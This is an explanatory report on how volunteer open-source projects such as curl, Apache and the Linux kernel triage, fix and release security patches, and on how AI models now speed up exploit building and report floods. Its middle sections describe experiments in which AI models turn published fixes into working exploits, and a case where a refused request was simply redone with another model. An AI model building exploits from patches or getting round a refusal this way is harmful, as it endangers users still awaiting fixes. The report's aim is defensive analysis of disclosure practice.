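# How volunteer open-source projects govern security when attacks take hours

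## How a volunteer project handles a security flaw

An open-source project consists of software whose source code anyone may read, change and pass on, and the people who look after that code. Maintainers have the right to accept changes to the code and often to publish new versions. Anyone else who sends in a correction, a test or documentation is a contributor. Companies, governments and private users run the software, usually without paying and often without the maintainers knowing. A security flaw is a mistake in the code that an attacker could use against the people who run it. When somebody finds one, the maintainers and contributors have to fix it.

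The group behind a volunteer project is often smaller than it looks. curl is a program and code library that other software uses to move data over networks. Its September 2026 version had 85 contributors, 55 of them new to the project, according to the release notes (Stenberg, 2026). But curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, had written 53% of all the changes in its code archive, as he reported in *My first 20,000 curl commits* (2026).

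Open-source volunteers are not always unpaid. The Apache Software Foundation, a US charity that looks after more than 200 projects, treats every contributor as an individual volunteer. Its *Read Ahead material for Software Security Meeting pre-call* (2022) states that employers pay many contributors, perhaps most, to work on Apache software, and that a contributor's employer has no bearing on their standing in a project. Others are unpaid. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts Kubernetes and other projects, notes that the maintainers who check security reports and write fixes often work in their spare time. Even paid maintainers rarely have a duty to the public. No law forces curl to fix its flaws, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop*. Its maintainers are bound by the project's reputation and, for the few who sell curl support, by their contracts with customers.

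A foundation gives a project a legal home but has limited power over it. The Apache Software Foundation sets common rules on trademarks, releases and the handling of security reports. It does not choose a project's technology or technical direction, or prescribe how its members develop software. If a project neglects its security reports, the foundation's security team advises and reminds it, then escalates formally, on a timetable that depends on the risk to users. The foundation has no staff programmers who could fix the flaw. It also does not know who needs the fix, because a company can build Apache code into a commercial product without signing a contract or telling the foundation.

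### How volunteers decide

Many projects decide by consensus, meaning that a choice goes ahead only when no member with a say still objects. Members need not agree on every detail. Under the Apache Software Foundation's guidance, they need only reach a decision "that everyone can live with". Projects usually decide everyday matters by lazy consensus, in which someone announces a plan on the mailing list, waits a set time, usually 72 hours, and proceeds if nobody objects. The foundation also recommends at least 72 hours for formal votes, so that people in every time zone can take part.

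Apache has different voting rules for code changes and releases. A code change that goes to a vote needs three votes in favor and none against. A vote against is a veto if the voter gives a technical reason, and only that voter can withdraw it. Members who strongly dislike a change but don't want to block it can cast a fractional vote, such as −0.9. A release needs at least three votes in favor and more for than against, and no one can veto it. In an emergency, one objector can therefore keep a fix out of the code but cannot stop a majority from releasing a version that is ready.

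The Apache Software Foundation denies in *How Apache Projects Use Consensus* that letting one person block a change leads to gridlock. This is plausible in ordinary development, because the author of a vetoed change can revise it and try again. But the foundation also acknowledges in its voting guide that a proposal without enough support may stall, which is tolerable for a new feature but leaves every user with the flaw when the proposal is a security fix.

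Volunteers still have good reasons to prefer consensus. Nobody can order them to work, so a decision may never be implemented if the people who would do the work reject it. Those who lose a bitter vote can leave, and a project like curl, where one person wrote half the changes, could lose most of its knowledge if that person left. A bad change to widely used software also reaches many users, and a lone objector may be the one who has noticed the problem.

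Not every project works this way. curl's disclosure policy mentions a "BDFL", or "benevolent dictator for life", a half-joking title programmers give to a founder who has the final say. Even at curl, several members of a small security team normally assess each report together.

### From report to installed fix

On August 5, 2026, Stephan Zeisberg of the firm Security Research Labs reported a memory error in libcurl, curl's code library. Under an unusual combination of settings, the library could keep using a piece of memory after releasing it. The curl project rated the flaw low in severity, and its advisory, *HTTP/2 server push UAF* (2026), lists five conditions that must all hold for the error to occur. Because the flaw was not urgent, it is a fair example of how the process normally runs. The process has seven stages: report, triage, private discussion, choice of fix, review and testing,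 release, and installation.

A report normally starts in private. Until October 2026, curl received reports through a closed tracker on the HackerOne website, which only the reporter and the security team could read. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) described a team of seven experienced maintainers who sent a first answer within an hour on average. Apache projects use private mailing lists instead, under the foundation's *ASF Project Security for Committers*. Projects don't plan any delay at this stage, so if a report sits unread, it is because they are short of people.

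The team then triages the report, checking whether it is real, new and serious and deciding who will handle it. Stenberg said this takes anywhere from a few hours to several days, and most reports turn out not to describe a security problem. The team gives the rest one of four severity levels, which determines most of the timing afterwards. Over about five years, only two of roughly eighty confirmed curl flaws rated above medium, so the team usually follows the slower schedule.

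A confirmed flaw also gets a CVE identifier, a public number such as CVE-2026-18924 that lets software companies, government agencies and system administrators be sure they are discussing the same problem. curl and Apache, among other organizations, can issue these numbers for their own software. The copy of the record in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-18924* (2026) shows that curl reserved the number for Zeisberg's flaw on the day of the report. If a project refuses to issue a number, the reporter can appeal to MITRE, the US nonprofit that administers the system. In one such case, according to Stenberg's *a CVE dispute* (2026), MITRE asked curl for its reasons on May 28, 2026 and again on June 15, then ruled in curl's favor on June 24. The possibility of appeal limits how much work maintainers can decline, because if curl ignored a real but trivial flaw, somebody else would give it a number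 anyway.

During the private discussion, the security team and the reporter work out what triggers the flaw and what an attacker could gain from it. They agree to keep it secret for a time, an arrangement known as an embargo, so that attackers do not learn of it before users can get a fix. This first deliberate wait carries risks. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* warns that attackers may find the flaw during the embargo, while users remain unaware of it, and that a fix written in private gets less outside scrutiny. Since October 26, 2026, curl has skipped this stage for flaws of low and medium severity and asked people to report them in public, because its maintainers could not cope with the number of reports. Stenberg, in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, accepted that this would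 give attackers a slightly longer opportunity, and limited the change to lesser flaws for that reason.

Whoever knows the affected code usually chooses the fix. Stenberg wrote the patch for Zeisberg's flaw himself. In an Apache project, the team agrees on a fix on its private list, then shows the reporter both the patch and the draft announcement. If the reporter stops answering, the team may go ahead without them. The choice is hard when closing the hole would also break something users depend on. OpenSSF advises maintainers to avoid such fixes wherever they can, because many users will be unable to install them promptly.

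Some projects publish a security fix before they disclose the flaw. Under the routine that Stenberg described in 2025, curl put fixes for minor flaws straight into its public code without mentioning security, and other people's machines tested the change for weeks before the release. For a serious flaw, curl's maintainers hold the patch back until about 48 hours before release. They would keep it private longer, but their test systems run only on public code. Apache's instructions also forbid any hint of a vulnerability in the note that accompanies a fix. An attacker can still read the change and work out what it repairs, and OpenSSF thinks that withholding details gains a few days at most.

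Then the project publishes a release. curl normally does so every eight weeks and saves minor fixes for the next scheduled date. Zeisberg's flaw became public on September 2, 2026, when curl (2026) announced ten advisories along with version 8.22.0. Bundling the fixes lets users update once instead of ten times. Projects also commonly delay a release to give a few days' private notice to those who package the software for others, and to publish early in the week so that administrators can install the update during working hours.

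The dates below come from curl's publications and from *Apache HTTP Server 2.4 vulnerabilities*, the security page for the Apache Software Foundation's widely used web server.

| Flaw | Project's rating | Reported | Fixed version released | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| curl, CVE-2026-18924 (Zeisberg's) | low | August 5, 2026 | September 2, 2026 | 28 |
| curl, CVE-2026-92392 | high | September 15, 2026 | October 14, 2026 | 29 |
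| Apache HTTP Server, CVE-2026-23918 | important | December 10, 2025 | May 4, 2026 | 145 |
| Apache HTTP Server, CVE-2026-119618 | critical | October 26, 2026 | November 11, 2026 | 16 |

Severity explains less of the variation in these times than one might expect. curl's serious flaw took a day longer than its trivial one, although the team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks to fix it. Stenberg wrote that the team could have moved faster but feared making new mistakes in a rush. The 145-day case is harder to defend. An Apache developer fixed the code one day after the report, but users waited another 144 days for a release containing the fix. For the critical flaw in October, the same project added a fix to its code and released it on the same day.

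A release protects users only after someone installs it, and a long series of people may have to handle it first. Many users get curl or the Apache server through a distribution, an organization such as Debian or Red Hat that packages software from many projects into one system. Programmers call the original project upstream and everyone who packages, adapts or runs its work downstream. A distribution's stable edition stays on old versions because new ones can change behavior that users rely on, so its packagers often backport fixes, rewriting them to work in the older version.

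Backporting fixes to older versions also takes labor, and packagers ration it. Debian's *CVE-2026-18924* page shows that the distribution's unstable development branch received the fix with a test version of curl 8.22.0, before the official release, while its two stable editions remained vulnerable, with the remark "Minor issue". Amazon Linux's *CVE-2026-18924* (2026) page listed a fix as pending for three editions on September 4. Fixes that Apache released on June 8 reached users of the smaller distribution Mageia 45 days later, on July 23, according to Mageia's *Updated apache packages fix security vulnerabilities* (2026). Where programmers have built a library into other applications, they may have to rebuild each one before the fix reaches its users. Once a project has ended support for an old version, it need not fix that version.

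Throughout this process, an attacker who knows of the flaw can use it on any machine that still lacks the fix. Maintainers developed their routines when attacks were slower. In *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI*, Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson (2026) observe that for 25 years coordinated disclosure, the practice of reporting a flaw privately and publishing it on an agreed date, ran at the speed of human work, and that AI tools can move faster. Keeping a flaw secret may give users little protection. Anthropic reported Apache's critical flaw on October 26, and Google researchers reported the same flaw on November 3, eight days before the fix came out. An attacker could have found it in that time as well. A week of testing can spare users a broken update, and a few days' notice can let distributions prepare their packages. It is much less clear what users gained from the 144 days in which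 a finished repair went unreleased. Each wait between the first report and the last installation raises the question of whether it protects users or only leaves them exposed.

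## How long attackers need

Whether a wait protects users or exposes them depends on how soon an attacker could be ready. For any one machine, the exposure window is the time at which the owner installs the fix minus the time at which an attacker can first use the flaw:

exposure window = time of installation − time of first possible attack

If the owner installs the fix before any attacker is ready, the result is negative and the flaw never endangered that machine. The release date affects the other two dates and can move both by the same amount, although it does not appear in the formula.

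CIRCL's *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026), an entry in the database of Luxembourg's computer emergency center, gives the dates for a flaw in cohttp, a library that programs written in the language OCaml use to serve web pages. The OCaml security team received the report on August 11, 2026. A proposed fix became public on August 14, and the release containing it followed on August 20. Suppose that nobody outside the project knew of the flaw before August 14, that attackers could work out an attack from the fix that same day, and that a website's operator needs two weeks to install any new release. The operator then installs the release on September 3, so attackers have a window of 20 days. If the maintainers had released the new version on August 14, the operator would have installed it on August 28, and the window would have been 14 days. Publishing both the fix and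 the release on August 12 would also have left a 14-day window, because attackers would have seen the fix two days sooner.

When a project publishes a fix and its release together, attackers can exploit the flaw for as long as the owner takes to install the release, minus the time needed to build an attack from the fix. If the owner installs it after two weeks, an attacker who needs a month is too late, while one who needs an hour has almost the whole two weeks. Many owners take far longer than two weeks. The credit-rating firm Moody's found a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be using (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*).

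The calculation is different if an attacker already knows of the flaw. Exposure has then already begun, so releasing the fix a day sooner shortens it by a day, provided that owners install the fix just as promptly. How much a project gains by hurrying therefore depends on whether attackers find the flaw independently, work backward from a published fix, or search for it after hearing a rumor.

### Finding the flaw independently

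AI can now find software flaws quickly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, worked with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and found a flaw in twenty minutes in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part that runs the programs inside web pages, according to Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* (2026). By June 2026 Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and had 23,019 findings, 6,202 of which it estimated were of high or critical severity. It had reported 1,596 of them, and maintainers had fixed 97. Some of the findings will turn out to be false alarms. But anyone with a comparable model could search the same public code, and the maintainers of most of those projects had not yet been told about the findings.

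The security firm Wiz found the flaw behind the PHP emergency of October 2026 two months before the fix came out. According to a timeline reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Wiz found it with AI tools on August 19 and had confirmed by August 21 that it worked against Drupal and WordPress, two widely used systems for running websites. The fix came out on October 21.

There is less sign that attackers are finding new flaws in bulk. Google's threat researchers counted 141 flaws that were both published and attacked from January to August 2026, against 127 in all of 2025 (Greig 2026, *Google*). They attribute the increase to fast attacks on serious flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days", which are flaws that attackers use before the software's maker knows about them. In one of Google's examples, an AI agent from the company Hacktron AI discovered a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's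 software on its own. The attackers Google observed began using the flaw after it was announced, one group within four days and five more within seven.

### Working backward from a fix

Once a project publishes a fix, attackers can read the change to learn what was wrong. Turning that knowledge into an exploit, meaning a working attack, used to take scarce experts days or weeks, which gave users time to update. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) note that the WannaCry worm struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft published the fix. In a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 known flaws.

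Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, then measured how long AI models need. They took 18 security fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine and gave each model the code change, the component's name, Mozilla's severity rating, and working copies of the program from before and after the fix. The models had no internet access and did not see the advisory or the original bug report. To prove it had found the right bug, each model first had to crash the old version but not the new one. Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, did this for 14 of the 18 fixes. The first crash took about 12 minutes, and 13 of the 14 came within 40 minutes.

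An attack takes more than a crash, so in the next stage a model had to read a secret file that the engine should have kept out of reach, again in the old version only. Mythos Preview succeeded with eight of the flaws in roughly 12 hours, the first in just under one hour. Claude Opus 4.8, a model Anthropic sold to the public, succeeded with two, with its safeguards turned off for the test.

Firefox is close to a best case for defenders because it updates itself. But the fixes in the study were in Mozilla's public code for a median of 19 days before they were released. In one case, a working exploit could have existed about 18 days before users could get the fixed version. curl's users face a similar gap with its minor fixes.

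The $2,000 price comes from a second experiment, on Microsoft Windows. The source code of Windows is secret, so the models had to work from the finished programs. The researchers chose 21 flaws that let someone with limited access to a machine take full control of it. Mythos Preview caused a crash with 18 of them, within six hours and for about $2,200 in usage fees. It built complete exploits for eight of them for $15,700, or just under $2,000 each. No other model tested built one. Mythos Preview also caused a crash with 13 of the 14 flaws that Microsoft had rated less likely or unlikely to be exploited, which casts doubt on ratings that assume a human attacker. Under Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that installs updates for organizations, a fix typically takes seven days to reach 90% of the machines, and it takes eleven days before they have to restart.

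Several features of the design favor the model. The Firefox tests ran on the JavaScript engine alone, so a real attacker would have to get through further defenses. The published times are the fastest of three attempts, and the Windows times exclude about two hours of preparation. Every fix in the study was already known to be a security fix, so the experiment did not test whether a model could pick out the security fixes that projects such as Apache and curl try to hide among ordinary changes. Xiao and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that one person can turn a month's fixes into exploits in an afternoon. More than half of the fixes in each experiment yielded no exploit, and the eight Firefox exploits took half a day.

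Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days* describes a trial in which Mythos Preview started with 100 published flaws in Linux, the open-source core of many operating systems. The model judged 40 of them usable and built working attacks for more than half of those. One attack took less than a day and cost under $2,000, and the model was given only the flaw's CVE number and a reference to the fix. In another test, the security firm Calif gave an agent only the web address of an Apple advisory, and the agent caused a system crash without human help.

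### React2Shell

Real attackers already needed only hours before these experiments. React is an open-source library for building websites, originally from Meta, and many companies run it on their servers. On November 29, 2025, the researcher Lachlan Davidson reported a flaw, soon called React2Shell, that let outsiders run commands on some of those servers without logging in. The React team published fixed versions and an announcement four days later, on December 3.

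Within hours of the announcement, Amazon's security team saw groups it linked to China trying to use the flaw. On December 4, one unidentified group spent 52 minutes sending 116 requests to an Amazon decoy server, correcting its attack as it went. Amazon also found that many of the attack programs then in circulation did not work, so the first successful break-in may have come later than the first attempts.

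The React team's four days from report to release were quick compared with the 16 to 145 days that curl and Apache took in the cases above. But that speed could help only against attackers who already knew about the flaw. Attackers who started from the announcement had about a week to attack a company that updated on December 10. They would have had the same amount of time if React had released the fix two days sooner and the company had taken just as long to install it.

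A smaller project had a similar experience in 2026. Attackers began exploiting a critical flaw in Marimo, an open-source tool for writing and running Python programs, 10 hours after its developers disclosed it, according to the security newsletter BagheeraAltered. The security company Sysdig found that the attackers had built their exploit from the developers' own advisory, so the details that help administrators judge the danger can also be enough for an attacker.

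### Searching after a rumor

Attackers may not need to see a fix to exploit a flaw. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist and OCaml maintainer, helped write the fix for cohttp. In a post that Willison (2026) discussed on August 28, he reported that probes for this type of flaw began reaching his website about ten minutes after the fix went up for public discussion. He also tried to rediscover the flaw with his own AI agents. Claude Fable refused, but DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with publicly downloadable weights, wrote a working exploit in under a minute from a vague description, according to tl;dr sec's *Bug Rumors → Exploits, Version Control DFIR, Agentic Worms*. In September, Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quoted Madhavapeddy's conclusion that he could find the exploit "just by knowing roughly what it was about".

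The two observations support different conclusions. The probes came after the fix was public, so they are evidence that someone watches open-source projects for fixes, but they are not evidence about rumors. Even the first conclusion is uncertain, because automated scanners constantly try this old and common type of flaw on websites, and the timing could be a coincidence. Logs from the days before August 14 would help settle this.

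The DeepSeek test is relevant to rumors, but it covered only one simple flaw, and the person running it already knew the answer, so he could point the agent at the right library and recognize success. A stranger who heard only that some OCaml library had a security problem would have to search many of them. The result is still worrying because each attempt takes only a minute or so, and wrong guesses waste little time. Anthropic's safeguard stopped its own model but made little difference, because another model could be used instead. If the result holds for other flaws, maintainers who keep a fix secret also have to keep quiet about which part of the software it concerns.

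### What the published averages measure

Several security firms publish figures for time to exploit, the time between the publication of a flaw or its fix and the flaw's first known use in an attack. The figures differ widely, probably mostly because the firms count different things.

Mandiant, which Google owns, has the best-known series on how long attackers take to exploit a vulnerability, counted from the release of the patch. A negative number means that attacks began before the patch was available. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports an average of 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. *The find-fix asymmetry* (2026), an analysis on a personal website, gives the averages for the years between as 44 days in 2020, 32 in 2021 and 2022, and 5 in 2023.

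The figure of −7 days is a mean, according to Mandiant's own announcement (Kutscher, 2026, in *M-Trends 2026*). *The find-fix asymmetry* takes it to mean that the median exploited flaw was under attack before its patch came out, but a few extreme cases can pull a mean far from the median. If attackers exploited nine flaws three days after the patch and a tenth 97 days before it, the mean would be −7 days, even though the median flaw was attacked three days after its patch. A negative mean also cannot show how quickly attackers turn a patch into an attack, because the cases that make it negative are those in which they needed no patch.

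VulnCheck, which catalogs flaws known to be under attack, measures the time to exploitation from a flaw's public CVE entry. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reports that the median time from that entry to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. For the third quarter, the security company Rapid7 reported that 71% of exploitation began within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). If that is a share of individual flaws, Rapid7's median is under a week.

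| Who counts | Which flaws | Clock starts at | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | flaws that attackers used in 2025 | release of the patch | mean of −7 days (estimate) |
| VulnCheck | nearly 500 that it added to its catalog, January to June 2026 | publication of the CVE | median of 80 days |
| Rapid7 | exploitation in its report for the third quarter of 2026 | disclosure | 71% within a week |

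VulnCheck counts every flaw that entered its catalog during the period, including flaws from years ago if the first evidence of an attack on them turned up in 2026. A few hundred of these older flaws would raise the median even if attackers hit the newest flaws within a day, so the tenfold difference between the June and September figures does not mean that attackers became ten times faster.

All three firms look only at flaws that somebody has attacked, and VulnCheck put the share of flaws with known exploitation at roughly 1.3%. The median time to attack for that small group can fall without anyone working faster. Suppose attackers used three flaws last year, after 10, 120 and 300 days, but this year they no longer bother with old ones and use only two, after 10 and 120 days. The median drops from 120 days to 65, although no attack came sooner. A surge in new flaws has a similar effect,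 since it gives attackers more recent ones to choose from. VulnCheck's median fell by a third, yet the share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of publication also fell, from 28.93% to 23.43%.

Figures also change meaning as people repeat them. AlgeriaTech News attributes to Mandiant the finding that attackers exploit 28.3% of CVEs within 24 hours of disclosure, but Mandiant's announcement doesn't include that number. The same percentage appears in a VulnCheck report on the first quarter of 2025, where it applies only to 159 flaws that attackers were already known to have exploited. If it applied to all 10,740 new disclosures that Google counted for August 2026, there would be about 3,000 newly exploited flaws in that month alone, but Google found 141 in eight months.

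The Atlantic Council's article also misapplies the $2,000 price to both the Firefox and the Windows exploits, but Xiao and colleagues calculated it for Windows only. Mandiant's often-quoted 22 seconds is how quickly one criminal group passes access to a hacked network to another, not how long it takes to build an exploit.

### The case that the danger is overstated

Patrick Garrity, the VulnCheck researcher behind its report, thinks AI is so far helping defenders more than attackers. Of 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI's help, attackers had used 14, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for finding flaws in widely used software, had produced more than 23,000 findings and 126 published CVEs, and attackers were known to have used one. Warnings about AI often cite Mandiant's figure of −7 days, but Mandiant did not blame AI for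 the break-ins of 2025. Kutscher wrote that the vast majority still came from human and systemic failures.

The 1.3% is weaker evidence than it looks because it is based on who found each flaw, whereas the experiments above concern who attacks it. An attacker can use AI to build an exploit for a flaw that a person found, and that attack would not appear among the 14. A flaw also does the most damage when an attacker finds it first and keeps it secret, and it would then be missing from a list of flaws that researchers had reported.

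Garrity's better argument is that early attacks did not increase. If AI were letting many more people turn fixes into exploits, the number of flaws under attack within a month of publication should have risen. It stayed at about 200 in the first half of 2026, while the number of new flaws climbed steeply. So through June, at least, attackers were not using most of the opportunities that the experiments suggest they had. One reason may be that attackers who have an exploit must still find targets, deliver it and avoid detection, as Xiao and colleagues point out.

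Google's data for the following months show a higher rate of exploitation, with 141 exploited flaws in eight months, or about 18 a month, up from 11 a month in 2025. The researchers noted that hackers are getting better at using AI to study patches. They were less certain about the cause of the increase, writing only that it was "possible" that attackers found it easier to build exploits for known flaws with AI than to discover new ones. The steps after the exploit are also becoming easier to automate. The newsletter tl;dr sec reports that the consulting firm Booz Allen had 18 AI models attack a realistic company network in a test, and two of them, Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra, completed the whole attack on their own.

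Any count of known attacks is also a minimum, because it leaves out attacks that nobody has noticed. Mandiant found that in espionage cases, intruders were inside a network for a median of 122 days before anyone detected them. A count that ended in June 2026 could easily miss spies who started using a flaw in May.

The skeptics are probably right that attackers will use few flaws, and the experimenters are probably right that attackers can use one quickly. Rushing out a release for every flaw in a volunteer project's queue would do more harm than good, because most of them will never matter to an attacker. For the few that let a stranger take over a machine on the internet, as with React and Marimo, maintainers should assume that attacks will begin on the day they publish.

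## Receiving and sorting reports

Before a project can rush out fixes for its few dangerous flaws, someone has to pick them out from all the other reports. In 2026 this sorting, or triage, took up most of some maintainers' working days, and at many projects it was where reports piled up.

### The steps of triage

The team first tries to reproduce the flaw by running the software and triggering the reported failure. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* lists what the developers need for this: the exact version affected, a description of the problem, any special conditions it depends on, and a reproducer, which is a small program or script that triggers it. They want the exact version because many reports concern bugs they have already fixed. The security team for PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the web, repeats the test on Linux, macOS and Windows. Daubois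 (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, explains that a crash on one custom build reveals little about the PHP that people use.

To decide whether a reproduced bug is a security flaw, the team compares it with the project's threat model, a statement of what the software protects against and what it assumes an attacker can already do. CNCF gives the example of a program that only a machine's administrator can run. If that program can do things reserved for administrators, it gives nobody new power, because its user could already do them. The kernel's developers ask whether a bug gives an attacker an ability they should not have on a correctly configured production system. Most reports sent to their security team turn out to be ordinary bugs. PHP's policy excludes problems such as malicious code written in valid PHP, crashes on non-standard builds, and bugs in PHP's built-in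 web server.

The team also compares the causes of reported problems to find duplicates, since two researchers can describe the same mistake by different symptoms. Private reporting makes duplicates more likely because reporters cannot see what others have sent. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" for this reason, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*. Maintainers were spending their time directing reporters to fixes that had been merged weeks earlier.

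The severity of a flaw depends on what an attacker can control, in what kind of application, and what they gain. Daubois finds that reporters gloss over these details more than anything else. curl's team rates each flaw only from curl's point of view, because it cannot know how people use the software.

Someone who knows the affected code then has to take over. The kernel's developers provide a script that looks up who maintains each file, and they expect reporters to run it and write to the maintainers directly. curl has fewer people to pass the work to. In *The pressure* (2026), Stenberg described spending almost all his days checking claims, judging their importance, writing patches, working out when each mistake entered the code and drafting advisories.

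Better reports take longer to assess, according to Stenberg's *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), slides for an October talk. Once the team has confirmed a flaw, fixing it is usually quick.

### The load in 2026

In August 2026 the team behind OpenSSL, an encryption library that much of the internet uses, told Infosecurity Magazine that its security inbox had gone from around nine reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70. In an account that Willison (2026) reproduced on April 3, longtime Linux kernel maintainer Willy Tarreau said the kernel's security list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier, then about ten a week, and between five and ten a day since the start of 2026. Reports to curl rose from three or four a week, by Stenberg's count in 2025, to more than one a day by May 2026.

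| Project | Earlier load, per month | Load in 2026, per month | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | about 9 | about 70 | Infosecurity Magazine |
| Linux kernel | about 9 to 13 (around 2024) | about 150 to 300 | Willison |
| curl | about 13 to 17 (2025) | more than 30 | Stenberg |

The monthly figures for the kernel and curl are converted from weekly and daily rates. OpenSSL's figures include enquiries, so they overstate the number of flaws reported, and Tarreau's figures are estimates. The direction of the trend is still clear. In an informal online poll by Stenberg, developers from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and Wireshark, said they saw the same trend (Stenberg, *High-Quality Chaos*, 2026).

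Reports also arrive in bursts. curl received 18 in 24 hours on May 14, a public holiday in Sweden, where Stenberg lives. He wrote in his weekly email of May 18, 2026, that 18 reports would have been two months' worth two years earlier (Stenberg).

Maintainers used to complain mostly about "slop", meaning reports that an AI model had made up. Stenberg wrote that the share of curl's reports that proved to be real vulnerabilities fell from more than 15% to below 5% in 2025. By April 2026 it was back at 15% to 16%, and he said slop was no longer a problem. Tarreau likewise found most of the kernel's reports correct. However, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey from October in which large projects suffered most from slop and their maintainers ranked burnout as their top concern. "Slop" can also mean poor AI-written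 code, so the survey may cover more than security reports.

Better reports mean more work because the team has to act on them. According to Linux Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release*, the number of vulnerabilities found per kernel release rose from around 500 for version 6.9 to nearly 2,000 for version 7.2. curl's October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities.

### Why the backlog grows

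Suppose that a team receives 70 reports a month, as OpenSSL does, and can deal with 30. The second number is an assumption, but not a strange one. Between July 1 and October 14, 2026, PHP's team published 15 CVEs and closed 106 reports that were duplicates, did not reproduce or did not describe a vulnerability. Counting each CVE as one report, that makes 121 decisions, or about 34 a month, and the team still had a backlog. With 70 arriving and 30 leaving, the backlog grows by 40 a month:

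backlog after *n* months = (70 − 30) × *n* = 40*n*

After three months, 120 reports are waiting. If the team handles 30 a month in order of arrival, the next report waits four months, even if it describes a flaw that would let a stranger take over a web server.

The team can avoid this by taking a quick look at every report on arrival. If each look takes a tenth of the effort of full handling, looking at all 70 reports takes as much effort as fully handling seven, which leaves capacity for 23. If seven of the 70 are urgent, the team handles those immediately. But it now finishes 23 reports a month instead of 30, so the backlog grows by 47 a month instead of 40.

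Early sorting saves effort only if it also removes reports. The Linux Foundation's Akrites project, which collects vulnerability reports for many open-source projects, estimates that about 30% of those it has received are duplicates, according to Infosecurity Magazine. At that rate, 21 of the 70 would be duplicates. If the first look caught them all, the team would have 49 reports left and could handle 23, so the backlog would grow by 26 a month. The team could still handle the urgent reports promptly, provided that the first look identified them. If it missed one in seven, one urgent report a month would wait with the non-urgent ones.

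curl's record suggests that an experienced team seldom makes that mistake. Stenberg wrote that the team could quickly place more than 90% of submissions below the "high" level, and it confirmed the serious flaw of September 2026 within hours, at a time of heavy load. That report came from a researcher at Anthropic and included a complete, working demonstration, so it was easy to recognize. A vague report of an equally serious flaw would be a harder test. Individual ratings can also mislead. Dan Lorenc, who runs the security company Chainguard, pointed out in a July update, which Infosecurity Magazine quotes, that AI models can combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. In that case each report looks harmless when the team sorts it.

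A burst of reports can create a lasting backlog even for a team that keeps up on average. If 30 reports arrive in a normal month and the team can handle exactly 30, then 18 extra reports in one day stay in the backlog indefinitely, because the team never has spare time to clear them. Stenberg said he avoided letting work accumulate because he could not know when the next such day would come.

Duplicate reports also suggest that a long wait is more dangerous, because when two strangers report the same bug on the same day, a third person may well have found it and told nobody. The kernel's developers therefore now ask reporters to treat any bug they found with AI as already public.

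### Reported but not fixed

Anthropic's disclosures are the largest public record of what happens to reports after they are sent. The 1,596 reported flaws and 97 fixes mentioned earlier are the totals as of May 22, 2026, which Coopersmith (2026) recorded on a public security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The newest count is from November 2.

| Anthropic's reports to maintainers | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
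|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of patched flaws doubled, but the number of unpatched ones tripled. The November figures come from Anthropic's dashboard (2026). Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company lowered several of its totals in November after finding that many of its reports duplicated one another. The gap in May was therefore probably somewhat smaller than it looked.

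The remaining 88% were not all neglected. Some reports were only days old when Anthropic made the count, and maintainers can decide that a bug is real but not worth fixing. The count would also miss any patch that nobody told Anthropic about. However, its definition of "patched" is generous, because it includes fixes that are in the code but that users may not have installed.

Maintainers had responded to 3,635 of the 5,087 reports, or 71%, but had patched fewer than a fifth as many. Most reports therefore reached someone who answered, and the delay came afterwards. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*. The same article puts the average time to fix a high- or critical-severity bug at two weeks, although only 75 of the 530 reported at those levels had a patch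 by then. If the average covers only the fixed bugs, it leaves out the slowest cases.

Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws by November, but the six outside security firms it pays to check them had reviewed 6,376. The company says human review is the step that limits its pace. Since paid professionals have a backlog, it's not surprising that volunteers working in the evenings fall behind as well.

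### Written rules and required proof

The team can cite a published threat model when it closes a report, and reporters can check it before they write. The kernel's developers added theirs in May 2026. Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, explained that automated tools were increasing the number of security reports, most of which should have been regular bug reports. CNCF recommends that the threat model list the kinds of bug that people often report but that the project does not consider vulnerabilities, and asks anyone who runs an automated scanner to give it the threat model first.

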